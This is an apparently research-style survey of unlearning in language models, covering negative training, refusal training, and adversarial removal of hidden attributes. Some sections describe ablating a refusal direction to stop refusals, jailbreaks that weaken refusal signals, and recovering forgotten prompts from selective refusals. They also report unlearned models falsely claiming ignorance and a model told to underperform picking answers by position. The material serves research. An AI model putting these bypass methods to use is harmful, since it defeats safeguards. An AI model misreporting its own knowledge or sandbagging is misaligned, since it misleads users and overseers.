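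Negative training can even make an answer more likely. In *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026), gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of the tokens in worked solutions by 0.143 but raised that of the final answers by 0.975, which makes a typical answer token about 2.7 times as likely. In a gentler run, the model stopped reaching the correct answer on eight questions it had previously got right, although the correct answer's log-probability didn't fall on any of them.

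Because a model uses the same weights for all text, negative training also damages its recall of text that the developer wanted to keep. Wang and colleagues measured how readily a model reproduces its training text, on a scale from 0 to 1. After gradient ascent on 5% of the TOFU authors, Llama-2-7B's score fell from 0.77 to 0.00 on the forget set and from 0.83 to 0.03 on the retain set. By their analysis, the early layers, which handle general features of language, changed the most.

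When a model breaks down like this, an answer's rank is little evidence of what the model once knew. Developers avoid the breakdown by stopping training early or by continuing to train on the retain set, and both make the target answer less likely to reach the bottom of the ranking.

### The squeezing effect

The runner-up in the four-option example was a wrong answer, but in a language model it may be a paraphrase of the target. In what Li and colleagues call the squeezing effect, the probability that training takes from the target moves to responses that were already likely, many of which are paraphrases of the target.

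Llama 3.2 1B was trained with NPO to forget 10% of the TOFU authors, then asked which language the fictitious author Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes in. The original model had answered with a sentence about writing in English to reach a global audience. After unlearning, the model answered, "She mainly writes in English." The probability of the original sentence had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, and a measure of word overlap had fallen from 1.00 to 0.20. The model still gives the answer, although both measures fell as they would after successful unlearning.

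This can happen because NPO penalises a particular sentence. Training makes "English" less likely after "Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in", but it never directly penalises "English" after "She mainly writes in", and the penalty doesn't necessarily carry over to that wording.

English is also an easy guess, and a reference model that was never trained on this author might give the same answer. To test whether the problem is more general, Li and colleagues sampled many responses from the original model and divided them by probability into the top 20%, the next 40% and the rest. They had another language model rate how close each response was in meaning to the original answer. The most likely responses were the closest. The NPO model's answers were almost as close, and considerably closer than those of a model retrained without the forget set, so the NPO model had retained information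 that the retrained model lacked.

Li and colleagues also tracked the probabilities during training. Gradient ascent and NPO both raised the probabilities of the likely responses at first. These stayed high under NPO but later collapsed under gradient ascent, along with everything else. When asked about another author's parents, the model trained with gradient ascent repeated the word "always".

In *ReLearn*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe a similar two-stage pattern that they call the probability seesaw. They looked at the five most likely tokens in the outputs of unlearned models. In Llama 2, training first pushed down the top token, and the second most likely token, which can also reveal something sensitive, took its place. With further training, that token fell too, and the probability moved to random tokens. The same gradient-ascent and NPO models answered a question about someone's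 postal address by repeating "at". In Gemma, one token had held nearly all the probability, and suppressing it led directly to a more even spread over random tokens.

The first stage is the squeezing effect. The second stage can't occur in the four-option example, because nothing there pushes the runner-up down. A real training run penalises many texts, and a token that is a harmless runner-up in one may be the penalised token in another.

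Squeezing reveals the answer at the top of the ranking, so an observer can simply read it in the model's output, but the least-likely rule would miss it. Researchers therefore have to be careful about what they rank, because a particular sentence can be very unlikely even when the fact it states is still the model's most likely answer.

### How often the target ends up last

Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* that pushing a target to the lowest rank would leave "recoverable anti-knowledge" in the model. In their view, a model that has successfully forgotten the target should rank it neither consistently first nor consistently last.

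They tested models that take images as well as text, using a benchmark with 500 invented people, each with a face and a biography. Each model learned about all of them and then had to unlearn 5%. This is how often the models picked the correct answer to four-option questions about the people they were supposed to forget:

| Model | Before unlearning | After gradient ascent | After NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
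| Qwen3-VL-4B | 49.2% | 41.7% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.7% | 52.5% | 54.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.7% | 49.2% | 43.3% |

All of these scores are well above 25%. The target answers haven't fallen to the bottom of the ranking, and many are still at the top. The score for gradient ascent on Qwen3-VL-8B is doubtful, because elsewhere the paper reports a drop of 39.17 points, which would mean a score of 22.5%. Even the lower score doesn't suggest inversion. Accuracy on retained questions was also only 22.6% in that case, so the model seems to have broken down and been guessing at everything.

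Other experiments also found incomplete suppression. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) presented ten four-option questions with the options in all 24 possible orders. The model answered 94.6% of the 240 versions correctly before unlearning and 47.5% afterwards. Li and colleagues tested negative training on the WMDP questions about biology and computer attacks, and their results were closer to the 25% expected by chance. NPO reduced accuracy from 64% to 27% in biology and from 45% to 30% in computer attacks, and none of the methods they tried reduced it below 26%.

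No published experiment seems to have found full inversion, where the target reliably ranks last, in a language model after negative training. For now, full inversion is a prediction from the mathematics of the losses.

However, few researchers have looked for it. Most report only how often the target comes first. An accuracy of 27% means the target is not always last, but it could still be last in many of the other 73% of cases. The tests' multiple-choice format may also hide some of the effect. Training that penalises the words "Jasper Norwood" does not directly penalise the letter B when that name is option B.

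### A target spread over all four ranks

Chen and colleagues designed a method to avoid inversion and then checked the ranks. It trains the model in three ways at once. An NPO penalty applies only to the words that carry the answer, such as the name in "The person's name is Jasper Norwood". The model learns to refuse by imitating a frozen copy of itself that is told in its prompt that it has no information about the person. The copy might still complete a half-written answer, so they block the target's words from its output. The method also trains the model on the questions it should still be able to answer.

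To see the ranks, they told the model to pick one of the letters A to D and compared the scores of those four letters, so the model could not escape by refusing. For Qwen3-VL-8B the correct answer came out as follows:

| | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning, 120 forgotten questions | 64.17% | 25.83% | 9.17% | 0.83% |
| After unlearning, the same questions | 15.83% | 30.00% | 30.00% | 24.17% |
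| After unlearning, 2,364 retained questions | 63.3% | 23.6% | 10.4% | 2.7% |

After unlearning, picking the option the model ranks least likely is right 24.17% of the time, no better than guessing. A ranking now provides about 0.04 of the 2 bits needed to identify the answer, down from 0.71 before unlearning, as measured by the entropy of the ranks. Chen and colleagues also considered an attacker who tries four rules, always picking the first, second, third or last option in the ranking, and keeps whichever works best on these questions. That attacker is right 30% of the time, but the best of the four rules would do at least as well on random rankings in 47% of cases.

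The percentages in the middle row stand for 19, 36, 36 and 29 questions. A sample of 120 is enough to rule out full inversion. The 95% confidence interval for last place runs from about 17% to 33%, so the least-likely rule is unlikely to work much more than a third of the time. A slight tilt toward last place is harder to rule out. Researchers would need about 600 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a rule that is right 30% of the time, and these 120 are not fully independent because they involve only 25 people (5% of 500).

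The low share in first place in the original order seems to come mostly from a preference for certain letters. A guesser would get 19 or fewer right only about 1% of the time, and in a person this would suggest that they were avoiding the correct answer. But when Chen and colleagues rotated the options so that each one appeared once in every position, the average accuracy rose to 27.7%. They report this control only for first place, so we don't know whether the share in last place would also change.

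Chen and colleagues compare everything with 25%, but the experiment has no reference model that never saw these people. Such a model might score above 25% by guessing someone's age or birthplace from the photograph. Without one, nobody can tell whether 27.7% reflects ignorance, a remnant of knowledge or slight avoidance.

For comparison, they also made the original model refuse without retraining it, using a method called steering. They calculated the average difference in its activations between prompts that asked for an answer and prompts that asked for "I don't know", and added this difference to the last layer. The steered model refused 92.5% of the questions and got none right. But when they disallowed refusal and compared the four letters, the correct one still came first 45.83% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Instructing the model to say "I don't know" gave a similar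 result, 43.33%.

### Which part of the method does the work

Chen and colleagues then removed the parts of their method one at a time:

| Version | Correct answer first, refusal disallowed | Accuracy on retained questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.2% | 59.8% |
| Full method | 15.8% | 62.3% |
| Without the penalty on the answer | 50.0% | 49.2% |
| Without the refusal training | 58.3% | 60.2% |
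| Without blocking the target's words | 21.7% | 57.0% |
| Without training on retained questions | 8.3% | 2.2% |

This table doesn't fit well with the paper's explanation that the penalty on the answer removes the knowledge. Without refusal training, the penalty lowers accuracy only from 64.2% to 58.3%, while refusal training without the penalty lowers it to 50.0%. Accuracy falls near chance only when the two are combined, and the experiment doesn't show why.

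The last row comes closest to an inversion in any of these studies. A score of 8.3% is 10 questions out of 120, and random guessing would score that low about three times in a million. But this version of the model had also stopped working and refused every retained question. Its low score could again partly reflect a preference for certain letters, since the paper gives no rotated results for it. Even if the avoidance is real, someone who ruled out the model's first choice and guessed among the other three would be right only 31% of the time.

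One robustness test is also ambiguous. Chen and colleagues started the model's reply with "The correct answer is:" and measured 1.67% accuracy. They interpret this as evidence that the knowledge is gone, because the opening bypasses refusal. But if the model had been choosing among four letters, a score so far below chance would be strong evidence of avoidance. It seems more likely that the model often refused anyway, in which case the test provides little evidence about whether the knowledge remains.

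### Aiming at ignorance instead of zero

A lower score on the forget set doesn't necessarily make a model more like one that never learned the material. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) compared unlearned models with retrained ones on test questions used in neither training nor unlearning. Models with lower accuracy on the forgotten questions tended to agree less with the retrained model, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.95 between accuracy and agreement. The study found no sign of hidden knowledge in its main experiments, where the unlearned models answered reworded or rearranged versions of the forgotten questions correctly about as often as the retrained model did.

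Wang and colleagues ran into a similar disagreement. They deliberately aimed to remove as much knowledge as possible, instead of trying to match a model that had never seen the data, and expected the two goals to agree in practice. They usually did. But in one experiment on 5% of the TOFU authors, a version of NPO that weights each token separately cut the model's ability to reproduce the forgotten text from 0.77 to 0.02, while the statistical test that compares it with the reference model gave exactly the same score as before unlearning. (Unusually low probabilities can themselves be a sign that something was removed.)

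The simplest loss that doesn't drive the target's probability towards zero trains the model towards maximum entropy, meaning equal probability for every option. With k options, the downward push on the target's logit is p − 1/k. In the four-option example, the push starts at 0.45, reaches zero when the target has 25%, and reverses below that. If training succeeds, no rule based on ranks can recover the answer.

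A model that never learned an answer does not usually give every option the same probability. *Negative Preference Optimization* tests this on a small scale with artificial data that has two labels. One method replaced the labels in the forget set with coin flips, which pushes the model towards 50–50. It was the only method that did not come very close to the retrained model's predictions on the forget set within 1,200 steps. The retrained model had learned from the retain set, where one label was more common, and nothing in that data pushed its predictions on the forget set towards 50–50.

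The problem is worse with a whole vocabulary. A model that gave all 50,000 tokens equal probability after "Harry Potter's two best friends are" would produce gibberish, and it would output "Ron" only once in 50,000 tries on average, probably less often than a model that had never learned the answer.

Masked distillation is meant to leave the other options in a sensible order. In *CE-U* (Yang, 2025), the model is trained to imitate its own current output with the target's logit set to minus infinity, so that the target gets probability zero and the other options share the rest. Working out the gradient shows that the downward push on the target's logit is p and that the other logits rise exactly as they do under unlikelihood training. Both methods therefore drive the target's probability towards zero, with the same drift towards the leading alternative. On the TOFU test, a p-value above 0.05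 means that the test can't distinguish the unlearned model from the reference model. Yang's method reached 0.16 when forgetting 1% of the authors in the dataset, but only 0.002 for 5% and about 0.00000001 for 10%.

Li and colleagues try to counter the squeezing effect by suppressing the model's likely alternatives along with the target. One version spreads the penalty at each position over the target and the model's current most likely tokens. If those tokens hold nearly all the probability, the gradient on free logits is almost the same as for gradient ascent with a smaller step, so this version may depend on how real models share weights. The other version samples whole answers from the model and adds them to the forget set. If "She mainly writes in English" is one of the samples, training penalises it too.

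Sampling whole answers worked modestly better. With Llama 3.2 1B and 5% of the authors to forget, it scored 0.58 on a combined measure of forgetting and usefulness, compared with 0.54 for NPO and 0.64 for the retrained model. With Llama 3.1 8B and 10% of the authors, it scored 0.64, compared with 0.63 for NPO and 0.65 for the retrained model. If the goal is ignorance, the method also has a drawback, because along with the paraphrases it suppresses some likely but ordinary wrong guesses that an ignorant model would make too.

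In *ReLearn*, Xu and colleagues reword each question in several ways and train the model on vague but relevant answers, rather than pushing the target down directly. When asked how fans can contact an invented person called Priya Gupta, the model learns to mention "conventional electronic communication channels" instead of giving her email address. On a set of invented private data, it withheld the forgotten facts 88% of the time and kept 74% of the others. An NPO model trained alongside it withheld 99% and kept 45%. ReLearn's training doesn't single out the target for the lowest score, so there is less reason to expect an inverted ranking. But the email address may still rank above other addresses, and a forced choice between several addresses would test this better than reading the vague answers.

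For future work, Yang also proposes a more general loss in which the developer chooses the target's final probability, r. The push on the target's logit becomes p − r, so training lowers the target's probability when it is above r and raises it when it is below. Setting r = 0 gives the masked method, and r = 1 gives ordinary training. Setting r to the reference model's probability would remove the incentive to push the target below that level, at least for the wordings the developer trains on. Researchers can measure that probability for TOFU's fictional authors, but for "Ron" they would need a version of Llama 2 that had never seen Harry Potter, or a good estimate of what it would say.

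## What a selective refusal reveals

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain questions, whereas negative training changes an answer's place in the ranking. If the model declines only some questions, an observer can find out which ones, even though the answers never appear.

### How refusal training works

The developer needs questions, so if the forget set is plain text, the first step is to convert it. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, had a language model turn biomedical documents into questions and answers. The developer then pairs each question with a refusal picked at random from a list ("I don't know" and the like) and trains the model to produce it, using the ordinary loss:

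L = −log P(refusal | question)

Meanwhile, training on the retain set keeps the model answering everything else.

Suppose the reply to the Harry Potter question can begin with "Ron", "Hermione", "cat" or "Sorry", with logits of 5, 4, 1 and 0. Each step raises the logit of "Sorry" and lowers each of the others in proportion to its current probability. Six steps of size 1, again treating the logits as free numbers, have this effect:

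| | Ron | Hermione | cat | Sorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.8% | 26.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| After six steps | 10.7% | 9.9% | 2.2% | 77.2% |

"Ron" loses the most probability because it started with the most. But as the probabilities of "Ron" and "Hermione" converge, training lowers them equally, so "Hermione" never becomes the more likely of the two. If an observer could rule out "Sorry", "Ron" would still be the most likely answer. By contrast, six steps of gradient ascent moved the target from first place to last in the earlier four-option example. Shared weights make a real model less predictable than this, but forced-choice questions do recover many answers from models that refuse.

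### What the model has to recognise

A model that refuses one question and answers another must compute something that differs between them, though the computation can be simple. If every question it was trained to refuse contains the words "Harry Potter", it only needs to detect those words, and a model that had never been trained on the books could do that equally well.

Refusal training may even encourage such shortcuts. *Refuse without Refusal* splits each reply used in safety training into a stock apology and an explanation of why the request is a problem. Training on the apologies makes models rely on words such as "shoot" and "blow up" instead of the meaning of the request, so a model might refuse to explain how to shoot a portrait. Training on the explanations alone reduced these false refusals.

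A refusal that depends only on the question reveals nothing about the answer, but it does reveal something about the forget set. Suppose a developer removes one of TOFU's 200 fictitious authors. An observer needs log2 200, or about 7.6, bits of information to identify the removed author, and can get all of it by asking one question about each author if the refusals are perfectly reliable.

A selective refusal can reveal the answer when the question already contains it. If a model refuses to say whether Paul O'Grady hosted the stag party in 2005 but answers "no" for 2004 and 2006, the refusal gives away the year. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a clinical assistant that a developer has trained not to connect a patient with HIV treatment. Anyone who finds that the model declines to discuss the patient and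 the treatment together has learned the secret.

### One direction for refusing

Researchers have looked inside models for the signal that triggers a refusal, mostly in safety training, where the model declines harmful requests. In 2024, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model they took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the hidden states within each group at a chosen layer and token, and subtracted:

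r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

The result, r, is a direction in the space of hidden states. Removing the part of each hidden state that lay along r largely stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions. The models also refused harmless instructions when r was added. These tests used 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions.

So in these models, refusals on very different topics depend on a shared signal. Arditi and colleagues said they didn't know what the direction, r, means. The models refused the harmful instructions and answered the harmless ones, so r could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two.

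Later work has shown that refusal is more complicated. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) traces the direction to a subset of the model's components. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) studies reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Steering these models' activations worked less well when the researchers kept the written reasoning fixed. Their decision to refuse depends on both the activations and the written reasoning.

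### Recognising harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by looking at harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They read the hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes fixed markers that the chat software adds after the instruction. They chose these positions because removing the markers makes a model refuse much less often.

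At the end of the instruction, the model's representations of harmful requests it accepted resembled those of other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, they resembled those of other accepted requests. Representations of harmless requests that the model refused resembled those of other harmless requests at the first position and those of other refused requests at the second. This suggests that the model registers harm first and decides a few tokens later whether to refuse. But Zhao and colleagues point out that the results at the end of the prompt could also mean that this position encodes harm too, and that the model misjudged these requests.

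To test this, they computed a harmfulness direction from the first position and compared it with the refusal direction. In Llama2 the cosine similarity between the two was only around 0.1, which puts them about 84 degrees apart. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not separate them. The researchers therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Their two worked examples come out like this:

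| Request | Unaltered model | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The bomb question is better evidence than the cake question, because the model would have answered "No" about the cake anyway. If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it to the bomb question should have made "Certainly" more likely. Instead, the model switched to "No".

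It is less clear whether the direction represents refusal in the full sense. A reader of the LessWrong version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that answering "No" to a question is different from refusing to answer it. One of the researchers replied that the direction may work more superficially, by making the model produce words associated with refusal.

A model can also recognise that a request is harmful yet fail to refuse it. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and some weakened the refusal signal while leaving the harm signal strong. A detector that uses the harm signal inside Qwen2 reached 75% accuracy on persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to detect unsafe requests. Zhao and colleagues also found that further training a model to accept harmful requests left the harm signal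 largely unchanged. *HARC* (2026) proposes training that links the harm and refusal signals, so that recognising harm leads more reliably to refusal.

These experiments show that a model can recognise a kind of request, but they don't test whether it could carry the request out. A model can classify a question about making a toxin as harmful from the toxin's name alone. To find out whether it also encodes the method, a researcher would have to bypass the refusal, check whether the instructions were correct, and compare them with those of a model that was not trained on the material. A lower refusal rate isn't enough to show this, because a model that has stopped refusing may invent its instructions.

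### Reconstructing the forgotten questions

Au and colleagues tested how much an outsider could learn from refusals after unlearning. They applied three unlearning methods to three models (Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Gemma-7B). They class the first method, NPO, with the refusal methods, although its loss only penalises the answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to prefer one reply over another, in this case a refusal over the old answer. LUNAR redirects the model's activations on forgotten questions towards those that accompany a genuine "I don't know".

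The observer could see only text, not probabilities or hidden states, and had no access to the forget set or the original model. They did have prompts from the retain set, which also mentioned the forgotten entity (a person, say, or a pair of companies). This overlap is realistic if a company removes someone's private data but keeps the public facts about them. The observer could use the retained prompts to list candidates and typical questions. If a developer had removed every mention of the person, the observer would have to get the name from somewhere else.

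With one forgotten entity, the results were as follows:

| Dataset | Candidates | Question budget | Entity identified | Forgotten prompts reconstructed | Reconstructions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUSK | 71 | 500 | 100% | 86.1% | 68.0% |
| PISTOL | 552 ordered pairs | 1,000 | 100% | 95.4% | 65.8% |
| TOFU | 223 | 5,000 | 100% | 87.3% | 57.6% |

The observer identified the entity with every combination of model and method. The reconstructed prompts are less impressive than the percentages suggest. About a third to two-fifths of them were false alarms, and the language model that judged them counted a prompt as reconstructed if it was on the same topic as a real one, even if the wording differed.

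The usual tests of unlearning would have missed this leak. After NPO on PISTOL, the models' replies had no word overlap with the forgotten answers, but the observer still reconstructed 96.1% of the forgotten prompts. (By the study's probability measure, the forgotten answers still scored 0.507, so an observer who could see likelihoods might have recovered more than the topic.)

Refusing a wider range of questions gave little protection. When a developer made a model forget the relation between two entities in PISTOL, the model often refused questions about related pairs too. These extra refusals sometimes led an observer who asked every possible question to pick the wrong pair, but the observer was still right 88.9% of the time. Choosing questions more selectively raised this to 100%.

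Au and colleagues also made models forget two entities at once. The observer always ranked the two forgotten entities above all the others but sometimes misjudged how many there were. For one pair of TOFU authors, the share of forgotten prompts reconstructed fell to 59.0%. Real forget sets may contain thousands of people, and Au and colleagues didn't test the method at that scale.

### Whether "I don't know" is true

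A refusal can also mislead the user if the model says "I don't know" when it still encodes the answer. "I can't help with that" avoids this problem because it makes no claim about what the model knows. Gu and colleagues call unlearning honest if the model stays capable and honest on retained material and consistently admits its ignorance of the forgotten material. None of the nine methods they tested on the biology questions from WMDP met this standard.

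They first measured how often each model refused to answer an open question. They then asked the model whether it was really sure it didn't know, and counted a "yes" or another refusal as standing by the first reply.

| Model | Refused at first | Refused and stood by it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.85% | 1.53% |
| RMU | 1.36% | 0.19% |
| RMU, then refusal training | 63.41% | 26.17% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.86% | 45.42% |
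| BLUR (a variant of RMU), then ReVa | 64.31% | 63.00% |

RMU brings multiple-choice accuracy close to chance, but the model rarely answers "I don't know". One RMU model invented a description when asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its risk to the heart. So for these models, losing knowledge is not enough to produce an "I don't know".

Refusal training makes a model say "I don't know" largely regardless of whether it has the relevant knowledge. A model that had only refusal training often gave this answer to open questions but still scored highly on multiple-choice questions about the same material. After RMU, the answer was more likely to be true, but the model maintained it only about 41% of the time.

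ReVa, Gu and colleagues' own method, starts with the RMU model and pushes its activations on forbidden text towards a refusal direction instead of a random one. The direction comes from 20 questions that the RMU model had refused. ReVa makes refusals more stable, but this is weak evidence that the model no longer encodes the answer. A model could keep an answer and still refuse consistently, and a model that tends to say "yes" to everything would pass the second round. Gu and colleagues describe stable refusal as necessary for honesty but not sufficient.

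They found a clearer case of a misleading "I don't know" in multiple-choice tests. When they added "I don't know" as a fifth option, E, models trained with gradient ascent or NPO chose it often. The models chose E about as often when its text was replaced with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California. When the researchers shuffled the positions, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19.24% of the time and the weather sentence 17.65% of the time, both close to the 20% expected by chance. The models had been choosing E for its position, much as Llama chose by position when Cacioli told it to underperform.

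### Refusing removed and unknown things alike

A refusal would reveal nothing about removal if the model treated removed items exactly as it treats items it never knew, which would require refusing both equally often and in the same words. Au and colleagues call this behavioural indistinguishability and propose it as a goal, but they don't build a defence that achieves it.

Even a small difference in refusal rates can reveal that an author was removed, because an observer can ask many questions. Suppose a model refuses 60% of questions about a removed author but only 2% of questions about authors it never knew. Each refusal then multiplies the odds that the author was removed, rather than never known, by 30. Averaged over refusals and answers, a question about the removed author supplies 2.4 bits of evidence. If one author in 200 has been removed, the observer needs about three questions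 to reach even odds. If the model instead refuses 50% of questions about unknown authors, each question supplies only 0.03 bits, and the observer needs about 260 questions, provided that the replies are independent.

LUNAR comes closest to testing the remedy. On Gemma-7B, it made the model refuse questions about the forgotten TOFU author in the same way as other questions it couldn't answer. This made the observer's task harder. Using the thousands of original wordings, the observer identified the author in only half of the Gemma-7B runs, but succeeded in all of them after pooling different wordings of the same question. Most of the candidates were authors the model knew well, so the forgotten author could still stand out for having too many gaps.

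Even a reference model might stand out in this way. A model that can answer questions about every other bestselling novel of the 1990s but not about Harry Potter would look suspicious, even if it really had no information about the books. Imitating ignorance therefore works best for people and facts so obscure that nobody would expect a model to answer questions about them.

The remedy can also conflict with honesty. Gu and colleagues' original model refused fewer than 2% of the biology questions, although models like it get about a third of the multiple-choice versions wrong. If a model usually makes up an answer when it lacks the correct one, it has to do the same for removed items, or they will stand out. Eldan and Russinovich's model did this with Harry's two friends. Gu and colleagues consider such inventions dishonest and more misleading than admitting uncertainty. A developer could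 satisfy both demands by training the model to say "I don't know" to every question it can't answer correctly, so that the removed items blend in. That is harder than training it to recognise a list of forbidden questions, because the refusals would have to depend on what information the model has.

### The case for a recognisable refusal

Yang and colleagues want the opposite: a model that has lost the knowledge and also declines recognisably when someone asks for it. Deletion alone, they argue, often leaves a model that produces gibberish or inventions, while refusal alone leaves the knowledge available to anyone who gets past it. Their method, Distinguishable Deletion, combines the two using a quantity called free energy:

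E = −T log Σ_i exp(V_i / T)

The energy is −T log Σ exp(V_i/T), where V_i are the logits and T is a constant. With T = 1, logits of 5, 4 and 1 give an energy of −5.33, while three logits of 0 give −1.10. Yang and colleagues take low energy as a sign that the model has a confident answer. They train the model to have high energy on forgotten questions and low energy on retained ones. If a reply's energy is above a threshold, the system replaces the reply with a refusal.

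On TOFU, this method detected 100% of the forgotten questions, with or without a jailbreak. The best alternative, a separate filter on an unaltered model, detected 95% to 97%. The replies to forgotten questions also scored higher for quality, and performance on retained questions hardly changed.

However, high energy does not prove that the knowledge is gone. Subtracting 100 from every logit raises the energy by 100 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a model could satisfy the forgetting part of the loss without forgetting anything. A uniform shift can't fully explain the change in Yang and colleagues' model, because its accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell from 64.6% to 25.7%. But accuracy near chance doesn't show that the knowledge is gone either.

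The method also makes the forget set easy to identify. A chatbot user can look for refusals, and someone with the model's weights can skip the refusal step and use the energy to test whether a question was in the forget set.

Whether this matters depends on why the developer removed the knowledge. If a company removes knowledge of biological weapons, the topic is no secret, and a clear refusal is safer for users than an invented answer. If it removes a patient's link to HIV treatment, a recognisable refusal could reveal what the patient wanted to hide. Refusing all questions about private people's health would protect that patient better, because the model would refuse in the same way whether or not the person had asked for their data to be removed. But this policy would also withhold harmless facts about everyone else, and it would protect the patient only as long as it had no visible exceptions.

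## Training hidden representations to defeat a classifier

Refusal training and negative training both act on a model's output, so the hidden layers can still encode the answer. A developer can also train those layers directly by attaching a classifier that detects the unwanted information and changing the network until the classifier fails. This approach is called adversarial removal. Before today's large language models existed, researchers worked on it mostly to hide attributes such as the gender or race of a text's author. They found that the information can remain in the activations even when the classifier fails.

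### Two networks trained against each other

An encoder turns an input x into activations h(x). A task classifier c uses the activations for something useful, such as telling positive tweets from negative ones. A second classifier, the adversary, predicts the attribute z that the developer wants to hide. Training changes the adversary to minimise

L(adv(h(x)), z)

and changes the encoder and the task classifier to minimise

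L(c(h(x)), y) − λ L(adv(h(x)), z)

Here L is the loss, y is the correct task label, and λ sets the weight on hiding the attribute. This is a minimax objective because training the adversary minimises the same loss that training the encoder maximises.

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced a simple way to train the adversary and the encoder against each other at the same time. It puts a gradient reversal layer between them, which passes activations forward unchanged. During the backward pass, the gradient travels from the loss through the adversary as usual, and the layer then multiplies it by −λ before it reaches the encoder.

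In *Adversarial Information Factorization*, Creswell, Mohamied and colleagues (2017) used adversarial removal to edit faces, for example to add or remove a smile. They wanted an encoding from which a classifier could not predict the smile, but their encoder's loss falls as the classifier becomes more wrong. This objective doesn't quite match the goal, because it rewards the encoder much more for making the classifier always wrong than for making it guess.

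### An encoder that flips a sign

The problem is easiest to see with a classifier that never changes. Let the attribute z be +1 or −1, equally often, and let the encoder output a single number, h = a × z, with a = 1 at the start. The classifier gives the value +1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−h)). Its loss is then log(1 + e^(−a)) for everyone, and a gradient-ascent step of size 1 lowers a by 1/(1 + e^a):

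| Step | a | Old classifier's probability for the correct value | Old classifier's accuracy | New classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.41 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.006 | 50.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | −0.49 | 38% | 0% | 100% |
| 5 | −1.11 | 25% | 0% | 100% |

After three steps the encoder has almost removed the attribute, but nothing in the loss stops training there, as in the earlier four-option example of gradient ascent. From the fourth step on, the old classifier is always wrong, but a new classifier trained on the new activations is always right because it learns the flipped sign.

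The new classifier also scores 100% at step 3, because it can multiply 0.006 by 160 to recover the original value. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) makes the general point that if an edit shrinks some directions in the activations without deleting any, a new linear classifier can compensate fully by changing its weights. In real data, noise can hide a signal once it is small enough, but this example has no noise, so only a = 0 removes the attribute.

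### When the classifier keeps adapting

Adversarial removal normally keeps training the classifier, so a flipped sign doesn't fool it for long. In the ideal version, the classifier is the best possible one for the current encoder at every moment. Pittaluga, Koppal and Chakrabarti (2018), in *Learning Privacy Preserving Encodings through Adversarial Training*, show that its average loss is then

H(z) − I(h; z)

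where H(z) is the uncertainty about the attribute and I(h; z) is the mutual information between the activations and the attribute. Flipping a sign doesn't change the mutual information, so it gains the encoder nothing. The loss reaches its maximum only when the activations contain no information about the attribute.

Nobody can train a perfect classifier after every encoder step, so in practice the two networks are trained together. Suppose the classifier in the example multiplies h by a weight w before computing its probability, and that w and a both start at 1 and have the same learning rate. For very small steps, w² + a² stays constant, so the pair moves around a circle. First a falls below zero, which makes the classifier wrong. Then w falls below zero, which makes the classifier right again, and a later rises back above zero.

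When w is zero, the classifier gives everyone a probability of 50%, as it would if the attribute were gone. But a is then −1.41, so the attribute is encoded more strongly than at the start. Someone who stopped training at that point and looked only at the classifier would conclude that the attribute had been completely removed. Freezing the encoder and training a new classifier from scratch tests whether it has.

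### What a newly trained classifier recovered

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, ran this test on tweets. Their encoder was an LSTM, a type of network now rarely used in language models. They trained it to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user, while training an adversary to predict the author's race, gender or age group. The race labels were guesses based on the author's location and choice of words. Each attribute had two equally common values, so chance accuracy was 50%.

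During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50% and stayed there. In the run that predicted sentiment and hid race, it stood at 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same tweets. It reached 56.0%. The other settings gave similar results:

| Task | Hidden attribute | New classifier, no adversarial training | New classifier, after adversarial training |
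|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the new classifier's advantage over chance in the first row, but only about a sixth of it for gender. Even 56% accuracy on one tweet could matter, because a majority vote over 100 tweets by the same person would be right about 89% of the time if the errors were independent.

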